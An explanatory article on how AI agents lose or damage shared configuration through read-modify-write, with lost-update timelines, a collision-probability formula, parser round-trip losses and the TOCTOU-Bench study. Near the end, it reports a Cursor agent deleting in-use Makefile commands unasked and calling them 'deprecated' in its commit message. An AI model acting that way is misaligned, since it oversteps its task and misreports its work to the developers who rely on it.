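# Read-modify-write of shared configuration by autonomous agents

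## What does it mean to change one setting by rewriting all of them?

Read-modify-write is a way of changing stored data by reading a whole setting, changing part of the copy, and writing the whole copy back over the original. People and programs have changed settings this way for decades, and it mostly works with a single careful writer. It gets risky with shared configuration, which is any setting that more than one person, program or AI agent reads or writes. Examples are the list of people who may open a company's files, the DNS zone that maps the company's web addresses to machines, and the settings file of a programming tool that a whole team uses.

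An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls. A language model only produces text, so a tool call is text in an agreed format, such as a request to run a command. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result to the model as more text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a loop in which each result informs the next decision, sometimes over dozens of actions. The agent's context is the running record of instructions, file contents and command output, and it is the model's only source of information about the current state of a setting.

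*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of several agents working on the same systems, starts from the fact that an agent can observe or change what it shares with others only through tool calls. If somebody changes a setting after an agent has read it, the old value stays in the agent's context, and the agent keeps reasoning from it until it reads the setting again or a message reports the change. According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds such a message when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk, but this does not cover a policy stored on a cloud provider's server.

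### Adding one name to a policy

Take an access policy for a company's stored files, in the format that Google Cloud uses (minus some bookkeeping fields, one of them a version token):

```json
{
  "bindings": [
    {
      "role": "roles/storage.objectViewer",
      "members": [
        "user:ana@example.com",
        "user:bo@example.com",
        "user:dee@example.com"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

Suppose a role, which is a named set of permissions, lets its members list and read some files. Ana, Bo and Dee have the role. Somebody asks an agent to add Cy. At about the same time, another process, perhaps a script that runs whenever an employee leaves, revokes Dee's access. Once both jobs are done, the role's members should be Ana, Bo and Cy.

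Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies* describes the procedure for such a change: read the existing policy, modify it, and write the entire policy. An agent does this with two tool calls. The first fetches the document into the model's context. The model then produces a new version with a fourth name in the list, either by retyping the document or by writing a small script that edits it. The second call sends the entire new document.

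The server receives a policy with four members. Nothing in the list marks cy as the change and the other three as copies. A manager who had decided to add cy and restore dee's access would send the same list, as would an agent whose copy was an hour old, or one that had never read the policy and had guessed the names. The write is a whole replacement, which sets the entire value regardless of what is there at that moment. Only the agent's context shows that the value is based on an earlier read, and the server has no access to that context.

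The alternative is a patch, a message that contains only the change to make. *HTTP PATCH* (Dusseault and Snell, 2010) distinguishes the two kinds of write for web requests. With the older PUT request, the sender supplies a modified version of the stored resource to replace what the server has, while with PATCH the sender supplies instructions for modifying whatever the server holds now. For the policy above, a patch would amount to "add cy to the members of this role" and would not mention dee. The request type does not always show which kind of write is being made. Google's call for setting a policy is a POST request, a type that often creates or adds something, but it replaces the whole policy.

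Whole replacement has the advantage of being idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. If the network drops the server's reply, the agent can send the document again and the list still holds the same four names. If the agent had instead sent an instruction to append cy, a retry might add cy a second time. But resending the whole document is safe only if nobody else writes in between. If someone removes dee before the retry arrives, the retry puts dee back.

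Lyu and colleagues use idempotence to sort writes into two classes. A "blind write" sets a value without depending on the one it replaces. The effect of a "read-modify-write" builds on the state at the moment the server applies it, as when a server appends an entry to a collection. The policy example uses "read-modify-write" in a different sense, because the agent makes the change on its own copy before sending anything to the server. The document the server receives therefore has the form of a blind write, even though the agent read the policy first.

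### Why whole replacement is so common

An agent often has to send a complete policy, even though "Add cy" would be a shorter message, because many interfaces for settings offer only one operation that returns everything and another that sets everything.

Cron, the scheduler on Unix systems, is an old example. Each user has one table, a text file with a line for every scheduled command, and typically wants to add a line, such as one for a nightly backup. In *crontab(1)*, the Linux manual page for the command that manages these tables, Vixie and Dean (2019) list ways to install a table from a file or piped input, print it, edit it and remove it, but no way to add a line. They also warn users against editing the stored files directly. The edit option replaces the whole table too, though it feels like a change in place. The Open Group's *crontab*, part of the standard that Unix systems follow,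 specifies that this option opens a copy and installs it when the user is done. An agent that uses commands instead of an interactive editor will normally print the table, add its line and install the whole text again.

The `crontab` command replaces the old table with whatever input it receives, even if that input is empty. The Open Group describes a typical mistake in which a user types `crontab` with no arguments and then ends the input, which erases every entry in the table. The Linux version requires an explicit dash before it accepts a new table typed at a terminal, but this check doesn't cover commands that run without a terminal, as an agent's commonly do.

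Cloud access policies follow the same pattern with more at stake. Google Cloud attaches only one allow policy to each resource, so everyone who grants or revokes access at the project level edits the same document. Usually they want to add one person to one role, as in the running example. Google Cloud's *Method* page for the call requires "the complete policy" and warns that the call replaces the existing policy and "cannot be used to append additional IAM settings" (IAM is the access system). The caller can add a mask that limits the write to certain fields, but the default mask covers the entire list of role grants. According to Google Cloud, a policy can hold up to 1,500 principals (the users, groups and program accounts that receive access), so whoever adds the last one must also send back the other 1,499.

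Amazon's storage service keeps files in containers called buckets, and each bucket can have its own policy. To change one statement in a policy, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells users to download the policy to a file, modify the file, and apply it back to the bucket, which is a simple case of read-modify-write. The sample policy on the same page has two statements. One lets anybody read anything in the bucket, and the other denies everybody the files under `secret/`. A user who wants to add a third statement has to send those two back with it. In AWS's *PutBucketPolicy* reference, the body of the request is a policy in JSON, the text format of the example above. The request's optional headers include a checksum and the expected owner of the bucket, but none records which version of the policy the sender had read.

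On Windows, the PATH variable holds the folders in which the system looks for programs, as one long string with semicolons between the folders. People nearly always want to add a folder. Microsoft's *setx* reference gives the command for setting such a variable permanently, and in its basic form the command takes a name and a value. There is no option to append. A Windows user, simo2000 (2022), in *setx command*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, tried the obvious workaround:

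```
setx PATH "%PATH%;C:\Apps\bin"
```

The command window replaces `%PATH%` with the current contents of PATH before starting `setx`, so `setx` receives a single string that doesn't mark which part is old and which is new. In this case, three years of software installations had made the old part long. `setx` cuts values off at 1,024 characters, so the user lost many of the entries, even though the command's last line of output reported success.

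Settings files differ from these four because an agent that edits a file usually does have a choice. Claude Code keeps its own settings in JSON files. Anthropic's published example has one list of things the agent may do without asking, such as running the project's tests, and another of things it may not do, such as reading `.env` files, where developers tend to keep passwords and keys. A typical change adds one command to the first list. People edit these files by hand, teams share one through version control, and according to Anthropic, Claude Code writes to some of them itself, for instance when a user changes an option in a menu or tells it not to ask again about a command.

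Anthropic documents two tools that Claude Code can use to change a local settings file. Write overwrites the file with the full content provided, and Edit replaces one exact piece of text with another. Claude is supposed to use Edit for partial changes. *CoCo CLI agent tools*, the reference for Snowflake's coding agent, describes the same split and the same preference for the narrower tool. But an agent with a command line can still rewrite the whole file by running a short script that loads the JSON, adds an entry and saves the result.

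### What can go wrong

Read-modify-write exposes a shared setting to three hazards. The first is the lost update, where a change disappears because a later write was based on an older copy. In the running example, the process revokes dee, and the agent then restores dee by writing back its document. The second is round-trip damage, where a parser, or a model retyping the text, alters or drops parts that nobody meant to change. The third is a race with the programs that use the setting, which read and sometimes rewrite it on their own schedule and can do so while the agent is halfway through its update.

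For many settings, a lost entry is a nuisance, such as a backup that doesn't run or a program that Windows can't find. But shared settings also hold access rules, and losing one of those can remove a protection. If the deny statement drops out of the AWS sample policy, the remaining statement lets anybody read the files under `secret/`. If the line about `.env` files drops out of a Claude Code settings file, the agent's instructions don't make up for it. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so a user's prompt affects what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. Anthropic also says that Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including edits to permissions, to the running session, so the loss can take effect without a restart.

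A write can also remove entries that grant access, sometimes with serious effects. Google Cloud warns that removing a service account, the identity under which a program runs, can leave services "completely inoperable", and that a caller can remove every owner from a project that belongs to an organization. AWS guards against one version of this by letting the account's root user read, replace or delete a bucket policy even when the policy denies that user access. People tend to notice these failures because something stops working. But when a write restores access that another process had just revoked, everything keeps working, and whoever regained access is unlikely to report it.

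## How is another writer's change lost, and why are agents prone to it?

An update is lost when one writer reads the configuration, another changes it, and the first then writes back its outdated copy. Suppose the agent spends five minutes between reading the access policy and writing it back, perhaps because it looks up Cy's address and checks that somebody approved the request. The script that handles departing employees runs during those five minutes.

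| Time | Agent | Other process | Members on the server | Members in the agent's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the policy | | ana, bo, dee | ana, bo, dee |
| 10:02 | Looks up Cy's address | Revokes dee | ana, bo | ana, bo, dee |
| 10:04 | Adds cy to its copy | | ana, bo | ana, bo, dee, cy |
| 10:05 | Writes the whole copy | | ana, bo, dee, cy | ana, bo, dee, cy |

Dee has access again, and neither writer gets an error, assuming the agent's write omits the policy's version token. The process received a success message at 10:02, which was correct at the time, and nothing prompts it to check again. The agent received one at 10:05. If the agent rereads the policy to check its work, it finds exactly the four names it sent, so the check passes.

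The process can also erase the agent's change. If the process uses read-modify-write too, and the agent writes between the process's read and its write, cy disappears instead. This is less likely because a script leaves a much shorter gap, and Cy would probably complain if it did happen.

Lost updates are much older than agents. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, a paper on how well databases keep simultaneous users apart, wrote the pattern like this:

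```
r1[x] ... w2[x] ... w1[x] ... c1
```

Transaction 1 reads item x, transaction 2 writes x, and transaction 1 then writes x based on its earlier read and commits, which makes the change final. The dots stand for anything else that happens in between. In the running example, x is the policy, transaction 1 is the agent, and transaction 2 is the process that revokes dee.

Their worked example uses a number that starts at 100. Both transactions read 100. Transaction 2 adds 20 and writes 120, then transaction 1 adds 30 to the 100 it had read and writes 130. Running them one after the other, in either order, would have given 150. A result is serializable if running the same writers one after another, in some order, would also have produced it. For the policy, both orders end with ana, bo and cy, so the outcome in the table, which has dee on the list, isn't serializable.

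The agent's write would have wiped out transaction 2's change even if the process had made it with a precise "remove dee" instruction. Whether the change is lost depends on what counts as x, which Berenson and colleagues allow to be anything from one row of a table to the whole table. If each membership were a separate item, the agent would write cy's and the process would delete dee's, and the two wouldn't collide. They collide because the interface treats the whole policy as one item.

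### Lost updates and stale reads

A stale read is a value that an agent still relies on after it has changed at the source. The lost update in the table involves one, because the agent's write could only undo a change that was missing from its copy. A stale read can also do damage without erasing anybody's work.

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on systems in which several agents work together, gives an example of a lost update in which two agents edit different functions in the same file, and whichever saves last erases the other's edit. In another example, one agent reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls `f_A` while a second agent renames that function to `func_A`. Both agents' work survives, but the program breaks because the new code calls `f_A`, which no longer exists.

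A related problem in databases is the non-repeatable or "fuzzy" read, in which a transaction reads an item, another transaction changes it, and a second read would return a different value. Berenson and colleagues show that a database that prevents fuzzy reads also prevents lost updates. It can do this by holding a lock on each item a transaction reads until that transaction ends. The two calls in the running example hold no such lock, and the agent never makes the second read that would reveal the change.

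### Why agents leave a longer gap

A script that adds one member to a policy can read, edit and write in a fraction of a second. With an agent, the model usually has to generate text between the read and the write. According to Yang and colleagues, this takes seconds to minutes, while simple tool calls finish in milliseconds. The agent therefore spends nearly all of the time between the read and the write generating text, and other writers can change the setting several times in that period.

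The gap between read and write also includes any time the agent spends on other work. If an agent reads a policy at the start of a task, works on something else for twenty minutes and then writes the policy, the gap is twenty minutes, even if it composes the final call in two seconds. The old member list in the agent's context looks the same as a fresh one.

*I Ran 3 Claude Code Sessions in Parallel for 8 Hours*, an undated blog post by Imoto, describes a case of the mechanism in the table above. It is one user's anecdote and also advertises the author's book. Imoto ran three sessions of Anthropic's coding agent on one project. Each had its own working copy of the code, so the sessions couldn't overwrite each other's source files, but they shared a folder of notes that Claude Code keeps for future sessions.

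In the seventh hour, one session read a notes file, added a section on what it had learned about audio buffers, and saved it. A minute later, another session added a section about an unrelated bug to the copy in its context, which predated the first session's change, and saved that, erasing the audio notes. Imoto discovered the loss the next morning by searching for the notes, and spent about $47 having a new session relearn the same things. According to the post, an index file had lost an entry in a similar way earlier that day.

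Imoto now sends writes to some shared files through a small script that locks the file only during the write, so that two sessions can't write at the same instant. But the second session had read the notes earlier, so with this script it would have waited for the lock and still erased the audio section. A lock prevents lost updates only if the writer holds it from the read through the write, and an agent that does this may block everybody else for minutes. Imoto's other main remedy is safer, because each session writes its notes to a separate folder and somebody merges the folders at the end.

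Agents can sometimes avoid a long gap between the read and the write. If the model writes a short script that fetches the policy, adds cy and writes the result back in a single command, the gap is about as short as an ordinary program's. The decision to add cy may still rest on old information, but the script sends the server a member list it has just read, with cy added.

### The chance of a collision

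A simple formula shows how much the gap matters. Suppose that other writers change the setting at an average rate *r*, at random moments, independently of each other and of the agent. In a gap of length *T*, the expected number of changes is *rT*. The number of such random events follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a chance of exp(−*rT*) that none of them falls in the gap. The chance of at least one collision is therefore:

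P = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

With one other write an hour, this gives:

| Gap between read and write | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.0014% |
| 30 seconds | 0.83% |
| 5 minutes | 8.0% |
| 1 hour | 63% |

An agent with a five-minute gap between reading and writing is almost 6,000 times as likely to have a collision as a fast script. With an 8% risk per edit, an agent that makes twenty edits one after another has an 81% chance of at least one collision.

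The rate *r* covers every write to the document, including writes to parts unrelated to the agent's change. For a Google Cloud project's policy, every grant or revocation at the project level counts. Each additional agent editing the policy raises the rate. When a write replaces the whole document, a collision nearly always erases the other writer's change, because the agent's copy doesn't contain it.

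The assumption of independent, random writes often fails, and I would expect the formula to understate the risk more often than it overstates it.

Settings tend to change in bursts. If an average of one write an hour comes from 24 writes in an eight-hour working day, and the agent works the same hours, the chance of a collision in a five-minute gap is 22%. Scheduled jobs often start on the hour, and a single event can set off both writers. If Cy is Dee's replacement, the request to add Cy and the script that revokes Dee may well run on the same morning, and the hourly average is then a poor guide to the risk. The formula overestimates the risk when people coordinate, for instance by agreeing on who may change the policy and when.

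Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested conditions close to the formula's. Simulated writers changed database records at random moments, while four scripted agents, without a language model, waited a fixed time before writing. With sixteen writers each making 20 changes a second, another write conflicted with 3–11% of attempts when the wait was 0.05 seconds, and 69–79% when it was 0.3 seconds. Given the results for the shorter wait and a constant rate of writes, the formula would predict only 17–50% for the longer one. A likely reason is that the writers picked recently created records. Agents that wait longer create fewer records, so each record receives more of the writes.

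Some collisions in this test were harmless because the random write only added something like an audit entry, which left the agent's action safe. With the longer wait and sixteen writers, unchecked writes had unsafe effects in 66% of attempts when 10% of the other writes were harmless, and in 24% when 70% were. The agents in this test changed only particular fields, however, and an agent that replaced whole records would have erased the harmless changes too.

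### How much of this shows up in agents' failures

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that people blame on poor communication between agents are really problems of concurrency, meaning that agents read and write the same things at overlapping times with too little to keep them apart. They limit the claim to systems in which agents share something that can change, such as a code repository or a message buffer. Where agents have separate inputs, they expect reasoning, planning or communication to matter more. Their evidence includes failure shares from two earlier studies, Silo-Bench and MAST:

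| Type of failure | Study | Share | Cause, according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents submit an answer too early | Silo-Bench | 37.2% | Nothing makes agents wait for each other |
| Agents fail to reach consensus | Silo-Bench | 29.9% | Conflicting states at the same time |
| Agents are misaligned with each other | MAST | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state |

The two Silo-Bench shares add up to 67.1%, but they don't establish that concurrency causes two-thirds of failures. Yang and colleagues assigned the causes in the last column themselves, and they acknowledge that current evaluations can't separate failures of capability from failures of concurrency. For example, an agent that answers too early may lack a signal to wait, or it may be bad at judging whether it has enough information. The shares show how much concurrency might explain within these categories, and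 none of them is a count of overwritten settings.

A comparison they cite from Geng and Neubig is more informative because it varies whether agents share a workspace. Teams of coding agents succeeded on 63.3% of tasks when each agent had an isolated copy of the code and the system checked the results when merging them. Without isolation, teams succeeded on 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% of a single agent. Lost updates and stale reads could produce such a difference, although the merge check may account for part of it.

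Yang and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the need for special machinery, because as the number of agents grows, a conflict becomes almost certain regardless of model quality. The formula supports them up to a point, since even an excellent model has no information about a write made after its last read. But the model still matters, because faster inference shortens the gap between reading and writing, as they point out, and a more careful agent might read the policy again just before writing.

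### TOCTOU-Bench

Security researchers call the underlying weakness "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). A program checks a condition, then acts on the result after the condition has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for studying this weakness in agents. It starts from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, an existing test in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. It leaves out tasks about malicious instructions hidden in data. It also leaves out tasks with fewer than two tool calls, because a race needs a check and a later use. This leaves 66 tasks.

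They then went through each task's reference solution by hand and labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable. In a vulnerable task, an early tool call reads the state of something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that state is unchanged, although a change in between could make the assumption false. The label means only that a race is possible, so the count doesn't measure how often other writers actually interfere.

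Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

- **Prompt rewriting** changes the user's request before the agent sees it. A model rephrases it to favour single-step actions, or a fresh check immediately before acting. This reduced the number of tasks with vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and made no safe task vulnerable. The researchers suspect that the requests were too explicit to leave the planner much choice.
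- **State integrity monitoring** tries to detect dangerous sequences. GPT-4o reads the descriptions of all the tools in advance and labels which ordered pairs could form a vulnerable check and use. While the agent runs, a monitor compares its calls with these pairs, and it stops the agent and alerts the user when it finds a match. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions but only 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent itself produced.
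- **Tool fusing** combines a vulnerable pair of tools into one that performs both steps without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

Tool fusing had by far the clearest effect. In the running example, a fused tool would read the policy, add cy and write it back in one call. With one other write an hour, cutting the time between the read and the write from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds lowers the chance of a collision from about 0.05% to 0.002%. But fusing works only if the model has nothing to decide between the two steps. An agent that must look at the current members to decide whether cy belongs there still needs a separate read.

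With all three defences together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these are percentages of the 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight tasks to five, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. Lilienthal and Hong also don't explain how only 12% of runs could be vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. The 12% may include only the runs that the monitor flagged. A monitor that catches 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66. In that case, the fall to 8% might mean only that the monitor flagged fewer runs, while missing most of the vulnerable ones both before and after the defences were added.

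Little follow-up work appeared at first. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found two on this kind of race, one of them the TOCTOU-Bench paper. Rashidi traces the races to the same root cause as permissions that outlast the task they were granted for. In both cases, a system checks something once and keeps relying on the result. The field has grown since. Zheng and colleagues list more than a dozen systems that check or coordinate agents' actions, nearly all from 2026.

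The other paper in Rashidi's count, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is about agents that operate a web browser. It shows that the race can occur within a single step. The agent reads a page, the model spends seconds planning a click, and the page changes before the click arrives. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load late and cover the spot where the agent meant to click. The researchers built test pages on which buttons move, prices change or sessions expire during that delay, and found the weakness widespread among ten open-source agents. An agent that edits a policy through a cloud provider's web console could face this race on any click, in addition to the longer one between loading the policy and saving it.

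Their defence watches the page while the model plans, checks for relevant changes just before the action, and cancels the action if it finds any. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't close the gap completely because browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page between the check and the click.

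## What gets damaged when a configuration is read and written back?

Read-modify-write can damage a setting even if nobody else changes it in the meantime. To edit the stored text, software has to convert it into another form, such as a list in a program's memory or tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) in a model's context, and then convert it back. Any detail that these conversions don't preserve is lost from the setting. In the running example, the agent might add cy correctly but delete a note about dee's access, or turn `bo@example.com` into `bob@example.com`, which may be a real person's address.

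### What parsers and serializers lose

A parser reads text and builds data that a program can work with, and a serializer turns such data back into text. Most parsers discard whatever the program doesn't need. Suppose a team keeps its access list in YAML, a format that is popular for configuration because people can easily read and annotate it:

```yaml
# Dee's contract ends in March
defaults: &base
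  retries: 3
  country: no

storage:
  <<: *base
  members: [ana, bo, dee]
```

Here `no` stands for Norway. The label `&base` is an anchor, and `<<: *base` inserts the labelled entries in a second place. An agent asked to add cy might write a short Python script that loads the file with PyYAML, a common library, appends the name and saves the result with the default options. The file then looks like this:

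```yaml
defaults:
  country: false
  retries: 3
storage:
  country: false
  members:
  - ana
  - bo
  - dee
  - cy
  retries: 3
```

Cy is on the list, but the comment about Dee's contract is gone. The anchor is gone too, so `storage` now has its own copy of the defaults, and its `retries` value will stay at 3 if somebody later raises the one under `defaults`. The keys are now in alphabetical order, which makes no difference to most programs, but a reviewer comparing the two versions has to find one new name among many changed lines.

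Norway's country code, `no`, has become `false` because PyYAML follows version 1.1 of the YAML standard, which treats an unquoted `no` as false. Version 1.2 treats it as ordinary text. A program with a version 1.2 parser would have read the original file correctly, but after the file is written back, it reads `false` as well.

In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, Davineni (2026) studied how agents edit files for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and rejected the parse-and-save approach because it loses comments, quoting and key order, which operators use to convey their intentions. An automatic conversion of settings in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also deleted a user's comment, according to the bug report *Configuration migration deletes comments*. Such a loss may matter more once agents edit the file, since a model can read and follow a comment like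 "don't remove this entry", which an ordinary program ignores.

Other round trips change the values themselves:

| Stored setting | After the round trip | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| `"deny": [".env"], "deny": ["secrets/"]` | `"deny": ["secrets/"]` | Many JSON parsers keep only the last of several entries with the same name |
| `"owner": 9007199254740993` | `"owner": 9007199254740992` | JavaScript normally stores numbers with 53 bits of precision |
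| `"member": "bo", "expires": "2027-01-01"` | `"member": "bo"` | An older program has no place for a newer field |
| `"password": "k7-Rw9"` | `"password": "********"` | The server masks secrets when it returns settings |
| A PATH of 1,500 characters | The first 1,024 characters | The Windows command `setx` has a length limit |

The harm from the duplicate `deny` entry depends on the program that enforces the rules. If that program also keeps only the last entry, `.env` was never protected, and the rewrite just removes the evidence of the mistake. If it applies both entries, the rewrite removes the protection for `.env`.

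The rounding starts above 2^53 (9,007,199,254,740,992). Just above that, JavaScript's ordinary numbers can represent only every second integer, so an account number ending in 3 may become a different account's number. Python reads the same integer exactly, so whether an agent's script causes this damage can depend on the language it's written in.

Losing an expiry date makes temporary access permanent. Google Cloud's documentation warns of a similar loss when a caller leaves out a policy's version token. The caller can then overwrite the policy with one in an older format, which removes all the policy's conditions.

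Besides cutting values off at 1,024 characters, `setx` can copy machine-wide entries into a user's own `PATH`. In a command window, `%PATH%` holds the machine-wide list of folders joined to the user's list, and `setx` normally saves the combined text as the user's list. The copied entries then stay the same when an administrator changes the originals.

When a configuration shows a password as eight asterisks, an agent may well recognize the mask, but it doesn't have the password. If the interface accepts only complete settings, the agent has no correct value to send unless the server treats the mask as an instruction to keep the old password.

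### When reading fails and the program saves anyway

The worst losses happen when a program can't read the file at all, carries on with empty settings, and later saves those. A user of pi, an open-source coding agent, lost a settings file this way because of one extra comma. A session log on Traces contains the user's report, the faulty code and the repair, which a developer had an agent carry out in January 2026. The loss took four steps:

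1. When pi started, it tried to read `settings.json`. The file had a comma after its last entry, which JSON doesn't allow, so the parser failed. The loading function printed a warning and returned an empty object, just as it did when no file existed.
2. To keep track of which release notes the user had seen, pi added an entry with its own version number to the empty object.
3. Before saving, pi read the file again to pick up any changes from outside. This read failed on the same comma and also returned an empty object.
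4. pi merged its one entry into that object and wrote `{ "lastChangelogVersion": "0.50.2" }` over the user's settings.

The third step is a sensible precaution against lost updates, and pi merged only the field it had changed. But both measures work only if the second read returns what is in the file. After the repair, pi records that loading failed and does not save until the user has fixed the file. The agent tested this with a file that contained three settings and a trailing comma, and a normal start left the file intact.

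The code editor Zed had a related bug, even though it tries to change only what is necessary. *Fix preserve settings during migrations* (OmChillure, 2026) describes how picking a different model in Zed's agent panel could erase the entire `agent` block of the settings file, when only `default_model` should have changed. Zed decides what to edit by comparing the old settings with the new ones. If the file contained outdated keys, a strict parser rejected it, and Zed logged the error and treated the old settings as empty. Everything then looked new, so Zed replaced the whole block. The fix, which Zed's maintainers accepted in March 2026, uses a more tolerant parser.

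Reports about other programs describe the same mistake:

- A developer at Mozilla ran a command that sets up VS Code for the project, and it removed the settings already in the file. VS Code allows comments and trailing commas there, but the command used Python's standard JSON parser, which doesn't.
- Bitcoin Core overwrote settings that it lacked permission to read, as ryanofsky (2021), in *settings.json overwritten if missing read permissions*, reported, because it treated an inaccessible file like a missing one.
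- In Inkscape's *Bug 866103*, deleting a single `>` from the drawing program's preferences was enough to make it replace them all with defaults on exit. One comment explains that the program couldn't distinguish a missing file from a malformed one.
- A computer crash emptied the preferences file of JOSM, a map editor. At the next start, JOSM wrote its defaults over the backup copy too.

All of these programs treated unreadable settings the same as settings that didn't exist yet. A program can safely create a new file when there are no settings, but if it can't read the existing settings, it should stop or at least leave the file alone.

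### The lens laws

Computer scientists have worked out what a faithful round trip requires. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bidirectional Tree Transformations*, describe a pair of functions that they call a lens. The function *get* takes the stored text *s* and extracts a view *v*, the part that a program or user works with. The function *put* takes a view, possibly a changed one, together with the original text, and produces the new text. A well-behaved lens follows two laws:

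GetPut: put(get(*s*), *s*) = *s*

PutGet: get(put(*v*, *s*)) = *v*

GetPut means that reading a setting and writing it back unchanged leaves the stored text exactly the same. PutGet means that the next read after writing a view returns that view.

An ordinary serializer can't satisfy GetPut if the parser drops anything, because it doesn't receive the original text. If two YAML files differ only in a comment, PyYAML builds the same data from both, so the serializer must produce the same output for both, and that output can match at most one of them. To preserve the comment, the writing step needs the old file as well as the new data.

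Agents often check an edit by reading the setting again after writing it, but this check is weak because it tests only one of the two laws, PutGet. In the example above, the script wrote `false` for Norway and the next read returns `false`, so the check passes. The rounded account number and the row of asterisks pass too. Comparing the result with the intended value would reliably catch only one loss in the table, the shortened PATH. To find the others, the agent has to compare the new text with the old and look for differences it didn't intend.

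A *put* function can satisfy both laws, GetPut and PutGet, and still do a lot of damage. For example, it could return the original file if the view hasn't changed, but write a new file with default formatting and no comments after any change. Adding cy would then delete every comment in the file.

Augeas, an editor for configuration files that David Lutterkort started at Red Hat, largely avoids this by building the lens for each format out of small lenses for its parts. Here is a file that assigns names to machines:

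```
# printer moved in May
10.0.0.5    printer   lp
10.0.0.9    backup
```

Augeas presents it as a tree, with one node for the printer's address and another for its name. The tree leaves out the spaces between them, but Augeas keeps track of the original text. If a user changes the printer's address to 10.0.0.6, Augeas writes the new address and takes everything else, including the uneven spacing, from the original file. It uses default spacing only for new entries, which have no original text. If a file doesn't fit its lens, Augeas reports an error and doesn't load it, which prevents a failed read from causing an empty write.

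This approach requires someone to write a lens for every format. Some libraries handle a single format, such as ruamel.yaml for Python, which keeps comments and key order. Neither approach helps when the server has already masked a password, because the program never receives the original text.

### What happens when a model retypes the file

An agent can avoid parsers by having the model output the complete new file. But a language model has no separate operation for copying text. It generates the 1,499 members it should leave unchanged token by token, just as it generates the one it should add, and it can get any of them wrong.

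Davineni measured how often this happens in 83 tasks, each of which changed a single value in a Kubernetes file, such as a memory limit or the number of copies of a program to run. The instructions were to change only that value and preserve all comments and formatting. Two models each rewrote the whole file five times per task, for a total of 415 attempts per model. A program then parsed the old and new files and compared every field.

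Claude Sonnet 5 made exactly the right change in 97.6% of attempts, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, did so in 2.4%. Nearly all of Flash's rewrites also changed other parts of the file, with an average difference of 921 lines.

Most of the tasks used one file of about 9,300 tokens. If a model gets each token wrong with a small probability *ε*, independently of the others, it reproduces *n* tokens without a mistake with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For a 97.6% chance of reproducing a file of this length correctly, *ε* would be about 2.6 in a million, and even that very low error rate leaves a mistake in about one file in forty.

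Sonnet's ten failures were concentrated in six tasks. Each of those tasks also had successful attempts, so an agent could pass a trial run on a task and damage the file the next time. Two tasks that changed the number of copies accounted for four of the failures. On five of the six tasks, some attempts dropped the field that the model was supposed to change. About 80 of the 83 tasks come from the same file, so the percentages could be quite different for other files. Davineni also develops a competing tool, in which the model only names the field and its new value.

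Text can also be lost to an output limit. In an early run of the experiment, the test software cut off the model's output at 4,000 tokens, less than half the length of the main file, and gave no error. Sonnet's success rate in that run was 2.4%. Davineni noticed and raised the limit, but an agent with a similar limit could save only part of a file and report that the job was done.

An agent can also delete settings it never read, because tools often shorten long results to save space in the model's context. An agent that reads only the first part of a settings file and then overwrites the whole file with it deletes the rest. Even if the agent notices that the result is incomplete, it can't reconstruct the missing settings without another read.

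A model that rewrites a whole file can introduce unwanted changes by trying to improve it, as well as by copying it incorrectly. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. They knew the smallest possible repair for each function, so they could measure how much more a model changed. For one bug that needed a single new line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly to check and clean the input. Both its version and the one-line repair passed the tests.

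When Zhu and colleagues told the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the models made about a third fewer excess changes on average and solved slightly more tasks. The tasks involved Python functions, which give a model more to improve than a list of members does. But an agent that edits settings through a script also writes code, and "use an empty object if parsing fails" is the kind of extra safeguard that caused the loss in pi.

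In *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, a post on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, HEMgreen (2026) describes what looks like unrequested tidying. A Makefile gives short names to longer commands, so that a developer can type `make test` or `make deploy`. HEMgreen's team had one of about 110 lines. In June 2026, Cursor's agent replaced it with a version of about 31 lines that contained little except new commands for updating databases. The commands for testing, deploying and running a local database were gone. The agent wrote in its commit message that it had removed "deprecated commands", but according to HEMgreen they were still in use and nobody had asked for their removal.

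The change was part of a commit that touched about 62 files, so reviewers could easily miss it. HEMgreen suspects the agent either didn't read the old file or misunderstood it. A reply from Cursor's side called it a possible "agent quality issue" and asked for the technical details of a repeat attempt, but HEMgreen declined to share them, so the cause remains unknown. The message about deprecated commands suggests the agent knew of the old commands and dropped them on purpose, but it could also have invented that explanation afterwards.

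### DELEGATE-52

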